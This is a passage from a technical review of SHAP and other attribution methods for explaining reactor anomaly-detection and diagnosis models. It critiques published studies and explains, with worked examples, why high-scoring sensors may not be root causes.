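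The 2020 paper illustrates its results with individual examples and gives no accuracy over all 20 events. For step 1, the group trained the autoencoder on only 16 of the events and plotted its error rising above the threshold for an event it had not been trained on. The other steps have one or two such plots each. The paper also does not discuss whether SHAP picked the right signals for the relief valve.

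A plausible list from this system is weak evidence that LightGBM relied on the signals in it, because the group had chosen each of the 46 inputs as a symptom of at least one of the events. Almost any ranking of these signals would contain several that an operator would accept as relevant.

### Which model SHAP explains

In the 2022 system, SHAP explains LightGBM and not the GRU autoencoder, although the paper's title names both. The 2020 paper uses SHAP to derive the basis of the diagnosis and, for the method, cites the paper by Lundberg, Erion and Lee that introduced TreeSHAP. Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *An Interpretable Time Series Data Prediction Framework for Severe Accidents*, also describe the 2022 system as applying SHAP to the LightGBM results. The display shows the operator that the autoencoder in step 2 has found an abnormal state, but not which signals led to that finding.

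The two explanations can differ a great deal because the autoencoder reacts to readings that do not fit normal operation, whereas LightGBM distinguishes between 20 events. Pressurizer pressure falls when the relief valve opens, but it also falls when a safety valve or the spray valve opens. The fall could therefore account for most of the alarm but do little to separate these three events. A normal spray flow contributes almost nothing to an alarm, yet it can be good evidence that the relief valve is open because it suggests that the spray valve is closed. An operator who mistook the SHAP list for a list of abnormal readings could look for a fault in a signal that is behaving normally.

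If the autoencoder in step 1 does not recognise the condition, LightGBM makes no diagnosis and SHAP has nothing to explain. The operator therefore gets a ranked list only for known events, which already have a name and a set of expected symptoms, and not for unfamiliar ones, where there is least other guidance. Stopping at step 1 is still safer, because otherwise LightGBM would give the unfamiliar event a wrong name and SHAP would list reasons for it.

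The same university group also tried explaining the alarm itself. Oh, Jo and colleagues (2022), in *Anomalies Detection by Unsupervised Learning Using Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, used the same simulator but no classifier. They took 115 of its 2,222 variables, from the reactor coolant system, the charging and letdown system, and the steam and turbine system. They trained on 64,000 records of normal operation, some of them made by adding noise to others. For the test, they simulated the pressurizer's spray valve suddenly opening by 33%.

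In this fault, the spray flow should rise and the pressure should fall. The heaters should then come on to restore the pressure, and the charging flow should increase to supply the spray. The detector flagged the reactor coolant system immediately and the other two systems before the reactor tripped. Oh and colleagues then ranked the signals by relative error, which is the difference between a signal's reading and its reconstructed value, divided by the reading.

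| Signal | Relative error |
|---|---|
| Pressurizer spray flow | 218% |
| Power of the proportional heaters | 100% |
| Charging line outlet temperature | 41% |
| Position of the auxiliary spray valve | 11% |
| Charging flow | 11% |

They next applied SHAP to the signal with the largest error, the spray flow, and sorted the inputs into those that contributed to the error and those that offset it, much as Antwarg and colleagues had done. Heater power, charging line temperature and charging flow contributed, while the spray flow's own reading offset the error by pulling the reconstructed value closer to the actual one.

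In this case the plain error ranking gave the operator the better clue, because it put the spray flow first and the spray valve was the failed component. The SHAP scores instead drew attention to the heaters and the charging system, which were healthy and responding as they should. The scores may still describe the autoencoder correctly, since they show which other readings led it to predict a different spray flow, but this is harder to interpret than a list of possibly faulty components. Oh and colleagues checked the result only against the known symptoms, which it matched.

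The group's later work returned to diagnosis. *Application of SHAP Method for Explanation of Abnormal State Diagnosis Model* (Oh, Park and Na, 2022) applies SHAP to a model that takes signal trends as images. *Abnormal State Diagnosis and Operator-centered Explanation Using XAI-based Deep Learning* (Koo, Kim and colleagues, 2023) covers explanations that refer to the plant's procedures.

### An autoencoder that repairs its inputs

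In *Representation Learning based and Interpretable Reactor System Diagnosis Using Denoising Padded Autoencoder*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2022) used an autoencoder to clean and compress the signals rather than to raise alarms. A simple classifier then made the diagnosis. They were concerned that electromagnetic interference and failed instruments would cause errors in models trained on clean data. They also argued that a black-box model saves little work, because an operator who isn't given reasons for a diagnosis has to repeat all of it by hand.

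Li and colleagues, at the Nuclear Power Institute of China, simulated 356 loss-of-coolant accidents in the HPR1000, a recent Chinese pressurized water reactor. The breaks were 0.1 to 35.1 cm in diameter and were in either the hot leg, which carries coolant from the core, or the cold leg, which returns it. The team recorded 38 signals twice a second for 100 seconds, or 7,600 values per accident. The model had to identify which leg was broken and how large the break was.

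They divided each signal's record into five 20-second segments, for 190 segments in all. During training they added noise and set a random share of the segments to zero to imitate temporary instrument dropouts. The encoder first passes the segments through four transformer blocks, in which the calculation for each segment can draw on all the others. An LSTM then processes the results, and a few final layers reduce them to a code of 128 numbers. The decoder has to rebuild the original record without the noise or gaps, so the network must learn to infer a missing signal from the ones that remain.

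For a cold-leg break of 15.1 cm, the group plotted the original, damaged and rebuilt signals for steam generator level, feedwater flow and coolant pressure. They increased the share of missing data from 20% to 40% and added noise, lowering the signal-to-noise ratio from 30 to 25. The rebuilt curves followed the originals fairly well. The often-quoted tolerance of 40% missing data is based on reconstructions of this kind, and the paper does not report diagnostic accuracy separately for each level of missing data.

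For the diagnosis, Li and colleagues fed the 128 numbers to four simple models and compared them with three networks of similar total size that worked directly on the damaged signals. The F1 score in the table combines the share of a model's positive results that are correct with the share of real cases it finds, and a perfect score is 1. The size error is the root-mean-square error, presumably in centimetres.

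| Model | F1 score, broken leg | Size error |
|---|---|---|
| Code + XGBoost (boosted trees) | 0.927 | 0.564 |
| Code + small neural network | 0.919 | 0.312 |
| Code + support vector machine | 0.908 | 0.649 |
| Code + random forest | 0.864 | 0.982 |
| Three networks without the autoencoder | 0.598 to 0.662 | 2.945 to 3.623 |

The autoencoder gives a large advantage. Guessing between the two legs would score about 0.5, so the networks without the autoencoder were of little use on damaged data. Li and colleagues trained on all 356 accidents and made the test set by adding fresh noise and gaps to the same 356. They considered this valid because no damaged record appeared twice. But every break in the test had also been in the training data, so the test measures tolerance of bad signals, not the ability to diagnose a break of an unfamiliar size.

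### Tracing scores from the code back to instruments

The compression makes explanation harder because XGBoost receives 128 abstract numbers, and knowing that number 57 was important does not help an operator. Li and colleagues therefore worked backwards in two stages.

They first used Kernel SHAP to score the 128 code numbers in the XGBoost models for location and size. (TreeSHAP would have given exact values, since XGBoost models consist of trees.) They took the absolute values of the scores, summed them over all accidents and both tasks, and scaled the sums to total one. This gave each code number i an overall importance, φᵢ.

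The second stage measured how strongly each instrument affects the code. The group replaced ten seconds of one signal with the constant 0.5, ran the encoder again and recorded the change in every code number. They did this for each ten-second stretch of each signal. They avoided zero as the replacement because the encoder had learned to treat zeros as gaps and fill them in. The score of an instrument m is then

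ψₘ = Σₙ Σᵢ ωᵢₘₙ × φᵢ

where ωᵢₘₙ is the change in code number i after the replacement of stretch n. An instrument scores highly if it has a strong effect on code numbers that are important.

Li and colleagues did not use SHAP in the second stage because 7,600 inputs would have taken too much computation and small changes to the inputs barely affect an encoder that tolerates noise. They calculated the scores for eight breaks between 9.1 and 9.7 cm. The water level in the reactor vessel ranked first, followed by the levels in the steam generator and the pressurizer, the highest average loop temperature, and the average temperature of loop 2.

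These scores connect the diagnosis to real instruments, but they are not Shapley values of those instruments, and the method can rank a signal with no effect on the diagnosis above one that matters. Suppose the code has only two numbers, z₁ and z₂, the diagnosis depends on z₁ − z₂, and SHAP gives each number an importance of 0.5. Replacing signal A raises both numbers by one, and replacing signal B raises only z₁. The method ranks A above B, even though replacing A leaves z₁ − z₂, and therefore the diagnosis, unchanged.

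| Signal replaced | Change in z₁ | Change in z₂ | Change in z₁ − z₂ | Traced score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | +1 | 0 | 1.0 |
| B | +1 | 0 | +1 | 0.5 |

Signal A's two effects cancel, so it has no influence on the result, yet it gets twice the score of signal B. This error occurs because the first stage discards the signs and the second stage never runs the classifier.

Another weakness is that the importance of the code numbers is an average over all 356 accidents, while the effect of the instruments comes from eight medium-sized breaks. A code number that matters in general may not matter for these breaks. Replacing one signal at a time also misses joint effects, as shown earlier with three sensors. This is probably a bigger problem here, because this encoder has learned to fill in a missing signal from related ones. For example, the temperatures of two intact loops may each get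 a low score because the other can take its place, even though the diagnosis would suffer if both were missing.

Li and colleagues mention validating the important parameters in their abstract, but replacing signals is part of how the ranking is computed, so it cannot also serve as a check on the ranking. As validation, they plot the five highest-ranked signals, which change over time in visibly different ways depending on the break. A signal must differ between breaks to be useful in diagnosis, but that difference alone is not sufficient, and they show no low-ranked signals for comparison. A deletion test would have replaced the top signals and measured how often the diagnosis changed.

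Li and colleagues could have avoided most of the computation by treating the encoder and the classifier as a single model and grouping each instrument's readings into one player, as ShaTS does. With 38 players, the usual setting for Kernel SHAP evaluates 2,124 groups of players for each background record, which is feasible for analysis after an event, though perhaps not for a live display. The scores would then apply directly to instruments, without having to be traced back to them.

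### Explaining a forecast

SHAP can also explain predictions of how an accident will develop. Fu and colleagues trained a GRU network to forecast the next value of one plant signal from the previous 50 time steps, and called its combination with SHAP "GRUS". They argue that complex models are more accurate but harder to explain, and that this lack of explanation falls short of nuclear plants' safety standards. They also argue that staff who can see what a forecast depends on will trust it more and can act before the accident gets worse.

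Fu and colleagues generated the data with MAAP5, a program that simulates severe accidents (those that damage the reactor core). They simulated a loss-of-coolant accident and a main steam line break, both at full power and with a 0.5 m² opening. They reduced 116 variables to 25 using correlation measures and expert judgement, trained the network, used SHAP to select the important inputs, and trained it again. The network forecast the coolant flow in loop 1 for the steam line break and the pressurizer pressure for the loss-of-coolant accident.

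| Accident | Average error, GRU | Average error, GRUS |
|---|---|---|
| Main steam line break | 0.086% | 0.059% |
| Loss of coolant | 0.355% | 0.037% |

The improvement suggests that SHAP is useful for selecting inputs. It is a limited test of the explanations, because a simpler way of removing weak inputs might have helped as much, and Fu and colleagues did not try one. They also point out that they had only one break size for each accident.

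The explanations were judged by whether they made physical sense. In the steam line break, the strongest influence on the forecast flow in loop 1 was the earlier flow in the same loop, as one would expect of almost any forecast one step ahead. The cold leg temperature and the air temperature in the upper containment were also among the five strongest influences.

Fu and colleagues give a physical reason for each. They argue that colder coolant flows faster because it is denser and so meets less resistance. They also argue that hot air in the containment leads to warmer coolant and then, through the control system, to more flow. The second explanation is hard to reconcile with the first, and with the usual course of this accident, in which the primary coolant cools down. The containment air gets hotter because steam is escaping into it, so the network may simply be using the air temperature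 as a measure of how far the accident has progressed. Their account of the cold leg is also contradictory. They write in one place that a falling temperature lowers the SHAP value but raises the forecast, which cannot both be true, and in another that a rising temperature lowers the SHAP value.

Researchers who check only whether an explanation makes sense may accept a wrong one. Almost every signal in a reactor has some physical connection to every other, so an engineer can usually find a reason for whatever ranking of signals the software produces.

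### Explaining doubt

A diagnosis would be more useful if the operator knew how much to rely on it. In *Uncertainty-Aware and Explainable Human Error Detection*, Reddy, Gursel and colleagues (2024) used SHAP to study which signals make a model uncertain as well as which make it accurate. Their models identify operators' mistakes rather than equipment failures, using data the team collected on a physical test bed.

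The work began with *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Identification of Human Errors in Nuclear Power Plants* (Kotla, Gursel and Daniels, 2023), which treated operators' wrong actions as the anomalies to detect. It used SHAP and LIME to report possible errors to the operators so that they could correct them. Kotla's master's project, *Uncertainty-aware and Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Identification of Human Errors* (2023), added groups of models and measures of uncertainty. The argument for combining explanations with measures of uncertainty is that operators need to know both how a model reached a decision and how reliable that decision is.

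Reddy and colleagues used two such measures, entropy and mutual information. If a model gives each possible error k a probability pₖ, the entropy is

H = −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ

Entropy is zero when the model is certain and one bit when the model gives two possibilities an equal chance. For a group of models, the mutual information is the entropy of their averaged probabilities minus the average of their individual entropies. It measures how much the models disagree.

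Suppose that four models each assign probabilities to two possible errors, a wrong valve and a wrong pump setting. If all four give each error 50%, the average is 50–50 and its entropy is one bit, but the mutual information is zero because the models agree. If two give the valve 100% and the other two give the pump setting 100%, the average and entropy are the same, but the mutual information is one bit. In the first case, the readings probably do not contain enough information to identify the error, and the operator needs another source. Disagreement as in the second case is more typical of a situation that was rare in the training data.

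SHAP can divide either number among the input signals, just as it divides an alarm score. A signal with a high score makes the model less certain, which could prompt an operator to check that instrument first. The instrument is not necessarily faulty, since an accurate reading of an unusual condition can cause just as much uncertainty. Reddy and colleagues conclude that the combination has "the potential of better explaining errors for the operators", which describes a possible benefit rather than a measured one.

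### Explaining break sizes and wrong answers

In *Enhancing Nuclear Power Plant Safety and Reliability*, Najar and Wang (2024) argue for SHAP as a way to create "glass boxes", models that let the operator see the effect of each variable and use experience to confirm or reject the prediction. They took 44,639 records of loss-of-coolant accidents from an open dataset made with PCTRAN, a simulator that runs on a personal computer. Their neural network used ten signals to classify the break as small, medium or large and to estimate the peak temperature of the cladding, the metal tubes that enclose the fuel.

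Najar and Wang built two versions of their system. In one, a first network classified the break and passed the result to a second, which estimated the temperature. This version classified 97.0% of the test records correctly. The other version used a single network for both tasks and classified 93.9% correctly, with an average temperature error of about 8 °C. Both versions tended to confuse medium with large breaks. Najar and Wang preferred the single network because it was smaller and faster, and applied SHAP to it.

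Steam generator pressure had the highest average score for both outputs. It was followed by the average coolant temperature and the hot and cold leg temperatures for the cladding temperature, and by the volume, pressure and average temperature of the coolant for the break size. Najar and Wang found the ranking consistent with engineering knowledge, reasoning that a loss of coolant hinders heat removal through the steam generators and so raises their pressure. They did not change or remove any signals to test whether the network depended on them.

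Some of their conclusions also go beyond what the scores support. They attribute the good temperature estimates to the network relying on a single kind of variable, temperature, although their own ranking puts a pressure first. In one record they examined in detail, the steam generator pressure raised the score for the break class and lowered the estimated cladding temperature. They read the negative sign as further evidence that the temperature estimate relies on temperatures, but a large negative contribution means that the pressure strongly influenced that estimate too.

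In their later study, *Explainable AI Models for Enhancing Operator Reliability During Reactor Design-Based Accidents*, Najar and Wang (2026) trained several classifiers on the concentrations of radioactive substances released in different accidents. A random forest combined high accuracy with a short computing time. This time they also applied explanation methods to the accidents the model had misclassified and compared the resulting explanations with engineering principles.

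SHAP is useful for examining a model's wrong diagnoses, because the engineer already knows the true accident and can look for the signals that led the model away from it. For example, if two accidents release similar mixtures of substances, the SHAP scores may show which substance the model needed as an input but lacked. The engineer can then test whether the scores identified the real reason for the error by correcting the suspected input or adding the missing one and checking whether the model now gives the right diagnosis. Agreement with engineering principles, the standard that Najar and Wang applied, cannot show whether the scores identified the real reason.

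## Why the highest-scoring sensor may not be the cause

Even a correctly calculated SHAP score can lead an operator to the wrong instrument. The score measures how much a reading changed the model's output compared with a baseline, but the operator needs to find the root cause, meaning the component failure or false signal that started the disturbance. Critics of Shapley-based explanations have given several reasons why a high score may not identify that cause. Most of them wrote about machine learning in general, but their objections also apply to reactors, where automatic control and duplicated instruments make some of the problems more serious.

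### Causes in the model and causes in the plant

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) defends one version of SHAP. It treats an algorithm's inputs as causes of its output and explicitly makes no claims about causes outside the computer. On this reading, a high score for charging flow means that the value of that input raised the alarm score, though the charging system itself may be working perfectly.

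When a small coolant leak starts to lower the pressurizer level, for example, the control system raises the charging flow to replace the lost water. In January 1981, the H. B. Robinson plant had a leak of 5 to 7 gallons a minute, which the NRC judged well within the capability of its charging system. *Q50 — PZR Safety Valve Leak and Charging Response*, a practice question for operator exams, gives an initial charging flow of 88 gallons a minute. At that flow, a leak of 6 gallons a minute would raise charging by about 7%, while the level settled close to its usual value. A signal at its baseline value scores zero, so the level might score near zero and the charging flow much higher. An operator who takes the highest-scoring sensors as the likely causes would inspect a healthy pump. Knowing how the control system responds can prevent this mistake, because extra charging with a steady level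 means that water is escaping somewhere.

A false reading can be even more misleading when it feeds a controller. *Q57 — PZR Level Channel I Fails High*, from the same set of practice questions, describes what happens when the level channel in control suddenly reads high. Charging drops to its minimum, the real level falls, letdown closes, the heaters turn off and eventually the reactor trips. By then many signals are abnormal, but most of them correctly measure changes that the controller caused.

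With a slow drift, the faulty sensor can even look normal. *Model-Free Detection and Accommodation of Sensor Faults for a PEM Electrolyzer* (2026) explains why for an electrolyzer, which splits water with an electric current. The controller keeps the measured current at the setpoint, so any measurement error shifts the real current. Suppose the set level in a reactor is 50% and the controlling channel drifts upwards by 5 points. The controller lowers the real level until the faulty channel reads 50% again, and the two healthy channels then read 45%.

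Suppose also that an autoencoder rebuilds each of the three readings as their average, 46.7%. The mean squared error is 5.6. With a baseline of 50% for every channel, SHAP attributes none of this error to the faulty channel and 2.8 to each healthy one. Ranking the channels by their individual errors would have found the fault, because the faulty reading is 3.3 points from its rebuilt value, while each healthy reading is 1.7 points from its own.

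The same problem occurs in buildings, where a control loop can mask or redistribute the signs of a faulty temperature sensor, as *Ground-Truth-Aware Stress Testing of a Closed-Loop Smart-Building Digital Twin* (2026) notes. It differs from the spillover inside an autoencoder, which *A scalable algorithm for identifying multiple sensor faults using disentangled RNNs* (2019) calls "smearing-out". Spillover distorts only the autoencoder's reconstructed values, and SHAP can often trace it to the faulty input. A controller that responds to a faulty reading changes the plant itself, so the healthy sensors really do read abnormal values.

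Some researchers have added causal knowledge to the method. Frye, Feige and Rowat proposed averaging only over orders in which causes are added before their effects, so that a signal that merely follows another gets no credit. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) instead changes the replacement step, so that a signal also gets credit for its indirect effects through other signals. Both methods need someone to supply the causal relations. In a reactor, the level sets the charging flow and the charging flow changes the level, so neither comes first unless the engineer separates the readings by time. The leaking pipe has no input of its own in the model, so at best these methods would rank its earliest symptom first.

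### Redundant channels share the credit

Plants measure important quantities with several sensors. Suppose that four equivalent pressure channels together add 0.30 to an alarm score, and one unrelated sensor, such as a room thermometer, adds 0.10. Shapley values assign equal credit to interchangeable inputs, so each pressure channel gets 0.30 / 4 = 0.075. The thermometer ranks first, although the pressure channels together contributed three times as much.

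Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) showed in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* that duplicate inputs can also change the conditional Shapley values of other signals. Suppose that steam flow alone raises an alarm score by 0.10, pressure alone also raises it by 0.10, and the two together raise it by 0.40. Each gets a Shapley value of 0.20. If engineers then count a second, identical pressure channel as a separate input, steam flow gets 0.233 and each pressure channel gets 0.083. Steam flow now ranks first, although neither the plant nor the model's output has changed.

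The usual remedy is to score the channels as a group. In *groupShapley*, Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas (2021) treat each group as one player in the Shapley formula, so its signals are all present or absent together. In the first example, pressure gets 0.30 and the thermometer 0.10. In the second, pressure and steam flow return to 0.20 each, however many pressure channels there are. The method also needs much less computation, since putting 50 signals into five groups reduces the number of terms in the formula by a factor of more than ten trillion.

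Adding up the individual scores afterwards is not a reliable substitute for scoring the group directly. In the second example, the two pressure channels would total only 0.167. Jullum and colleagues prove that the sum equals the group's own score if the groups are statistically independent and the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each group. An autoencoder that compares signals across groups meets neither condition.

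Grouping loses detail, which is a serious drawback for instrument faults. A single score for "pressurizer level" would not show which of the three level channels had drifted. Six of the 20 events in the diagnosis system of Park and colleagues are failures of individual instrument channels, and a display that showed only groups would be least useful for those.

The Owen value avoids some of this loss by dividing credit first among the groups, then among the members of each group. *Dimensions of Power* (2026) recommends it for signals that belong to the same body of evidence, and *Why Groups Matter* (2024) recommends it whenever the inputs have a known group structure. A display could list pressure first, at 0.30, and let the operator open the entry to see the four channels. Someone still has to define the groups, and Jullum and colleagues found no standard way to do so. They suggest grouping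 signals by type or by how strongly the signals depend on one another, and comparing several groupings.

Retraining can also reorder redundant channels, because two equally accurate models may rely on different members of a correlated pair. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) gave a computer-checked proof that when inputs are strongly correlated, no ranking can at once reflect each model, stay the same after retraining and put every input in order. In a survey of 77 public datasets, 68% had unstable rankings. Averaging the scores of at least 25 separately trained models reduced reversals to below 1%, but it leaves interchangeable inputs tied.

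Four equivalent pressure channels should be ranked as tied. The theorem concerns overall importance in a model, not the explanation of a single alarm, so it does not establish how often an operator's display would change. It is still a reason for caution about published rankings of reactor signals that come from one trained network.

### Combinations that physics forbids

To compute marginal Shapley values, the software replaces some of the present readings with readings from normal records, and these may not fit the present readings it keeps. In the pressurizer, water and steam are normally in equilibrium, so the pressure determines the temperature. Water boils at about 345 °C at 15.5 megapascals, a typical operating pressure, and at about 311 °C at 10 megapascals. A steady pressurizer cannot be at 10 megapascals and 345 °C, yet marginal replacement tests the model on such pairs.

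Suppose that during a planned cooldown the pressure and temperature of the pressurizer fall together. The detector has learned this pattern and doesn't react to it. A radiation monitor reads slightly high and adds 0.10 to the alarm score, whatever the other readings are. To explain the score, the software also tries each of the other two readings without its partner:

| Present readings kept | Rise in alarm score |
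|---|---|
| Pressure | 0.60 |
| Temperature | 0.20 |
| Pressure and temperature | 0.00 |

Pressure adds 0.60 if it joins before temperature and −0.20 if it joins after, so its Shapley value is 0.20. Temperature gets −0.20 by the same calculation, and radiation gets 0.10. The scores correctly add up to 0.10. But pressure's score comes entirely from two plant states that never occurred, and it still ranks first, ahead of radiation, the only signal that raised the alarm.

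Kumar and colleagues object that a model has learned little about the artificial inputs that Kernel SHAP creates, so its output for them is a poor guide to its behaviour on real ones. They cite an experiment by Slack and colleagues, who built models that discriminated illegally on real cases but behaved differently on the artificial inputs. Kernel SHAP's explanations therefore made the models look fair. With an autoencoder, artificial inputs can distort the sensors' scores even if nobody designed the model to mislead.

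Conditional replacement would solve the problem in this example. If the pressure is low, it fills in a matching low temperature, so neither reading raises the alarm and radiation ranks first. But it no longer shows clearly which inputs the model uses. Janzing and colleagues demonstrate this with a model that returns its first input and ignores its second. Each input is either 0 or 1, and the two are always equal. When both are 1, the output is 0.5 above its average. Marginal values assign all of this difference to the first input, while conditional values assign 0.25 to each. Conditional values could therefore mislead an engineer who wanted to know whether a model would still work with one pressure channel out of service. They are also harder to estimate, especially in the rare conditions that matter most.

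Kumar and colleagues call the choice a "catch-22". Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, reply that each version suits a different purpose. They tested this on two cases:

- For loan applications, they trained a model to predict default, ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value and replaced up to ten of them with average values. The marginal ranking lowered the predicted risk much more.
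- For gene activity in leukaemia patients, they simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. The conditional ranking found more of the 40, because it gave credit to correlated genes that the fitted model had left out.

Their distinction between marginal and conditional values is useful for reactors. Engineers checking a detector for unwanted dependence on one instrument need marginal values, while an investigator looking for all the signals associated with an accident may learn more from conditional ones. But both tests used linear models, in which each input's effect does not depend on the other inputs. Such models do not react unusually to impossible combinations of inputs, so the tests do not cover the main risk of using marginal values with an autoencoder. Conditional values do not identify root causes either, because symptoms that always occur together share the credit.

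*Local Additive Feature Attribution* recommends that every study state which version it calculates. It also describes a compromise that calculates marginal values using only realistic combinations of signals. This requires a good model of which plant states are realistic. For accidents, engineers would probably have to get that model from a simulator.

### The baseline decides the question

SHAP compares the detector's present output with its average output over the background data. Kumar and colleagues point out that this average may not correspond to any real situation. If the background mixes data from full power and shutdown, SHAP compares the present output with that of a state no reactor operates in.

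In the example of the drifting level channel, the readings are 50%, 45% and 45%, and the total error to explain is 5.6. The answer depends on the normal level that the engineer uses for comparison:

| Baseline for all three channels | Faulty channel | Each healthy channel |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.0 | 2.8 |
| 46.7% | 3.7 | 0.9 |
| 45% | 5.6 | 0.0 |

All three baselines are plausible if the normal level varies with reactor power, and all three sets of scores add up correctly apart from rounding. The 50% baseline gives all of the attribution to the healthy channels. The 46.7% baseline is the closest to the present readings of any state in which all three channels agree, and it gives the faulty channel the highest score.

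Noorchenarboo and Grolinger (2025), in *Explaining Deep Learning-based Anomaly Detection in Energy Consumption Data*, chose background data on this principle. They used electricity records from a home, a factory, a clinic, a shop and an office building. Ten types of network forecast consumption from 48 hourly records of ten features, and they treated unusually large forecasting errors as anomalies. For each anomaly, they selected the 100 most similar training records, giving more weight to features that were important overall. They then compared explanations based on these records with those based on a random background.

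The month and other date features dominated the explanation of one anomaly in the home when the background records were chosen at random, but past consumption and the weather became more prominent when the background records were similar to the anomaly. This makes sense if the similar records came from about the same time of year, because the date could then explain little of the difference between them and the anomaly.

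The team measured how much each feature's score varied from one anomaly to the next. Across five explanation methods and five datasets, similar backgrounds reduced this variation by about 38% on average. The reduction was statistically significant in 15 of the 25 comparisons.

| Building | Reduction in variability with Kernel SHAP | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| Home | 44.0% | yes |
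| Factory | 70.3% | yes |
| Clinic | 35.7% | yes |
| Shop | 32.4% | no |
| Office | 52.1% | yes |

Noorchenarboo and Grolinger present this as greater stability and reliability, but lower variability does not make an explanation correct. Different anomalies may have different causes, in which case their scores should differ. Some of the reduction may also be automatic, because the scores add up to the gap between the output and the background average. Similar records probably make that gap smaller, which shrinks the scores and their spread. Noorchenarboo and Grolinger did not test whether repeated calculations for the same anomaly agreed more closely, or whether the explanations identified the true cause.

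For a reactor alarm at 80% power, normal operation at 80% power still seems a sensible background for comparison. The main danger is a slow fault. If the background includes records from after the drift began, the faulty sensor will differ little from its baseline and lose much of its score.

An operator may also want to know what would happen if a reading changed slightly, but Shapley values are a poor guide to this. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a model whose output is 2 − (x − 1)². At x = 1 the output is 2, and the average output in their example is 0, so x gets a score of +2. Yet moving x in either direction from 1 lowers the output.

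*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves this more generally for methods, including SHAP and integrated gradients, whose scores add up to the change in output from the baseline and which score an input separately when the model treats it separately. A model can be constructed with any chosen behaviour near the present reading and any chosen score, by changing only what the model does further away. The score alone therefore can't guarantee a better answer than random guessing about whether the output would rise, fall or stay the same if the reading changed slightly.

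The theorem concerns the worst case over a wide range of models, so the team also trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets. They tested whether explanation methods could tell if increasing an input would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to that input at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost all the tests. Simple gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but not on images. Valve positions and pump states are on/off inputs. For such inputs, *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) adds that an input that appears in none of the minimal rules behind a decision can score higher than one that appears in some.

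These results matter less when SHAP is used for the comparison it is designed to make, between the present state and a baseline that may be distant. For questions about small changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task precisely and running the model many times. In one of their examples, about 20,000 runs are enough to test whether a model is sensitive to a 5% change in ten inputs, with no false positives and a detection rate above 90%. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of inputs tested together. However, an engineer needs only one more run to find out whether an alarm would clear if one pressure reading returned to normal.

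### Scores for events outside the training data

SHAP scores sum to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the background data, even when the input is unlike anything in the training data. Suppose a diagnosis model trained on 20 events is given data from a different one and assigns "relief valve open" a probability of 0.95. If the average probability on the background data is 0.05, the signals' scores sum to 0.90, just as they would if the valve were really open. Some of the signals will probably fit the diagnosis, since the data must resemble that event in some way to produce it. The operator cannot tell from the total, or from how neat the list looks, that the true event is not among those the model can diagnose.

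People may overlook such problems. Kumar and colleagues cite a study by Kaur and colleagues in which many data scientists misunderstood SHAP output but still used it to decide whether a model was ready to deploy. They also cite an experiment in which Weerts and colleagues found no evidence that SHAP helped people judge whether a prediction was correct. Neither study involved reactor operators.

The system of Park and colleagues makes no diagnosis if its first autoencoder does not recognise the condition, but this only partly solves the problem. An event that closely resembles a known one may still pass this check and receive a wrong diagnosis with a convincing list of reasons.

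The sensor scores for an anomaly detector can mislead when readings go far beyond the training range, because they then depend on how the network extrapolates. Two autoencoders that perform equally well on normal data may reconstruct an extreme pressure reading quite differently, and so rank the sensors differently for the same alarm. Engineers could test for this before installation by training several detectors on the same normal data, running them on simulated accidents, and checking whether the same sensors rank highest.

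## Tests that compared explanation methods on reactor data (2022 to 2025)

Attribution methods often rank the signals differently for the same diagnosis. Most studies of reactor models have judged the rankings by whether they made physical sense. In October 2023, two South Korean teams published more systematic comparisons. A team at the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute (KAERI) replaced the highest-scoring inputs of an accident diagnosis model and measured how fast its output fell. Another team, mainly from the Ulsan National Institute of Science and Technology, counted how many of the top-ranked signals came from the detectors that a simulated fault had disturbed most.

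### Three methods that use the network's internals

KAERI's team compared gradient SHAP with integrated gradients, on which gradient SHAP builds, and with DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, defined the integrated gradients score of input i as

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ] dα

Here F is the model's output, x the current readings and x′ the baseline. The integral is the average slope of F between x′ and x. In practice, 20 to 300 gradient calculations are enough to approximate it.

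Integrated gradients scores and Shapley values computed from the same baseline have the same total but can divide it differently among the inputs. For example, an alarm score might equal the smaller of two symptoms, which both start at 0 and now stand at 1 and 3. Integrated gradients attributes the whole rise of 1 to the smaller symptom, because that symptom sets the score all along the straight line from the starting values to the current ones. Shapley values give each symptom 0.5. Sundararajan and colleagues called the choice between these results "somewhat subjective", although they had proved that integrated gradients is the only single-path method that always treats interchangeable inputs alike. Other researchers found counterexamples to some of the original uniqueness claims. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution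 Method*, then gave four sets of conditions that only integrated gradients satisfies.

DeepLIFT, which Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, introduced, avoids the repeated gradient calculations. It runs the network once on the present readings and once on a reference input, and records the difference, Δ, at every neuron. Two rules then divide the difference in the output among the inputs:

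- Where a neuron computes a weighted sum, input i contributes wᵢ × Δxᵢ, its weight times its difference.
- Where a neuron applies a curved or kinked function to a single value x to give y, the "Rescale" rule multiplies the contributions by Δy / Δx.

A single backward pass chains these factors together from the output to the inputs. For example, suppose that either of two radiation monitors, A and B, is enough for a diagnosis, and the output is 1 − max(0, 1 − A − B). When both monitors go from 0 to 1, so does the output. The expression 1 − A − B falls by 2, from 1 to −1, while the maximum falls by only 1, so the factor is 0.5 and each monitor scores 0.5. Both of the simpler methods would give both monitors a score of zero, because resetting one monitor would not change the output and the gradient at the present readings is zero. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight*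 (2023) explains that DeepSHAP, a variant that Lundberg and Lee proposed, averages DeepLIFT scores over many references to approximate Shapley values.

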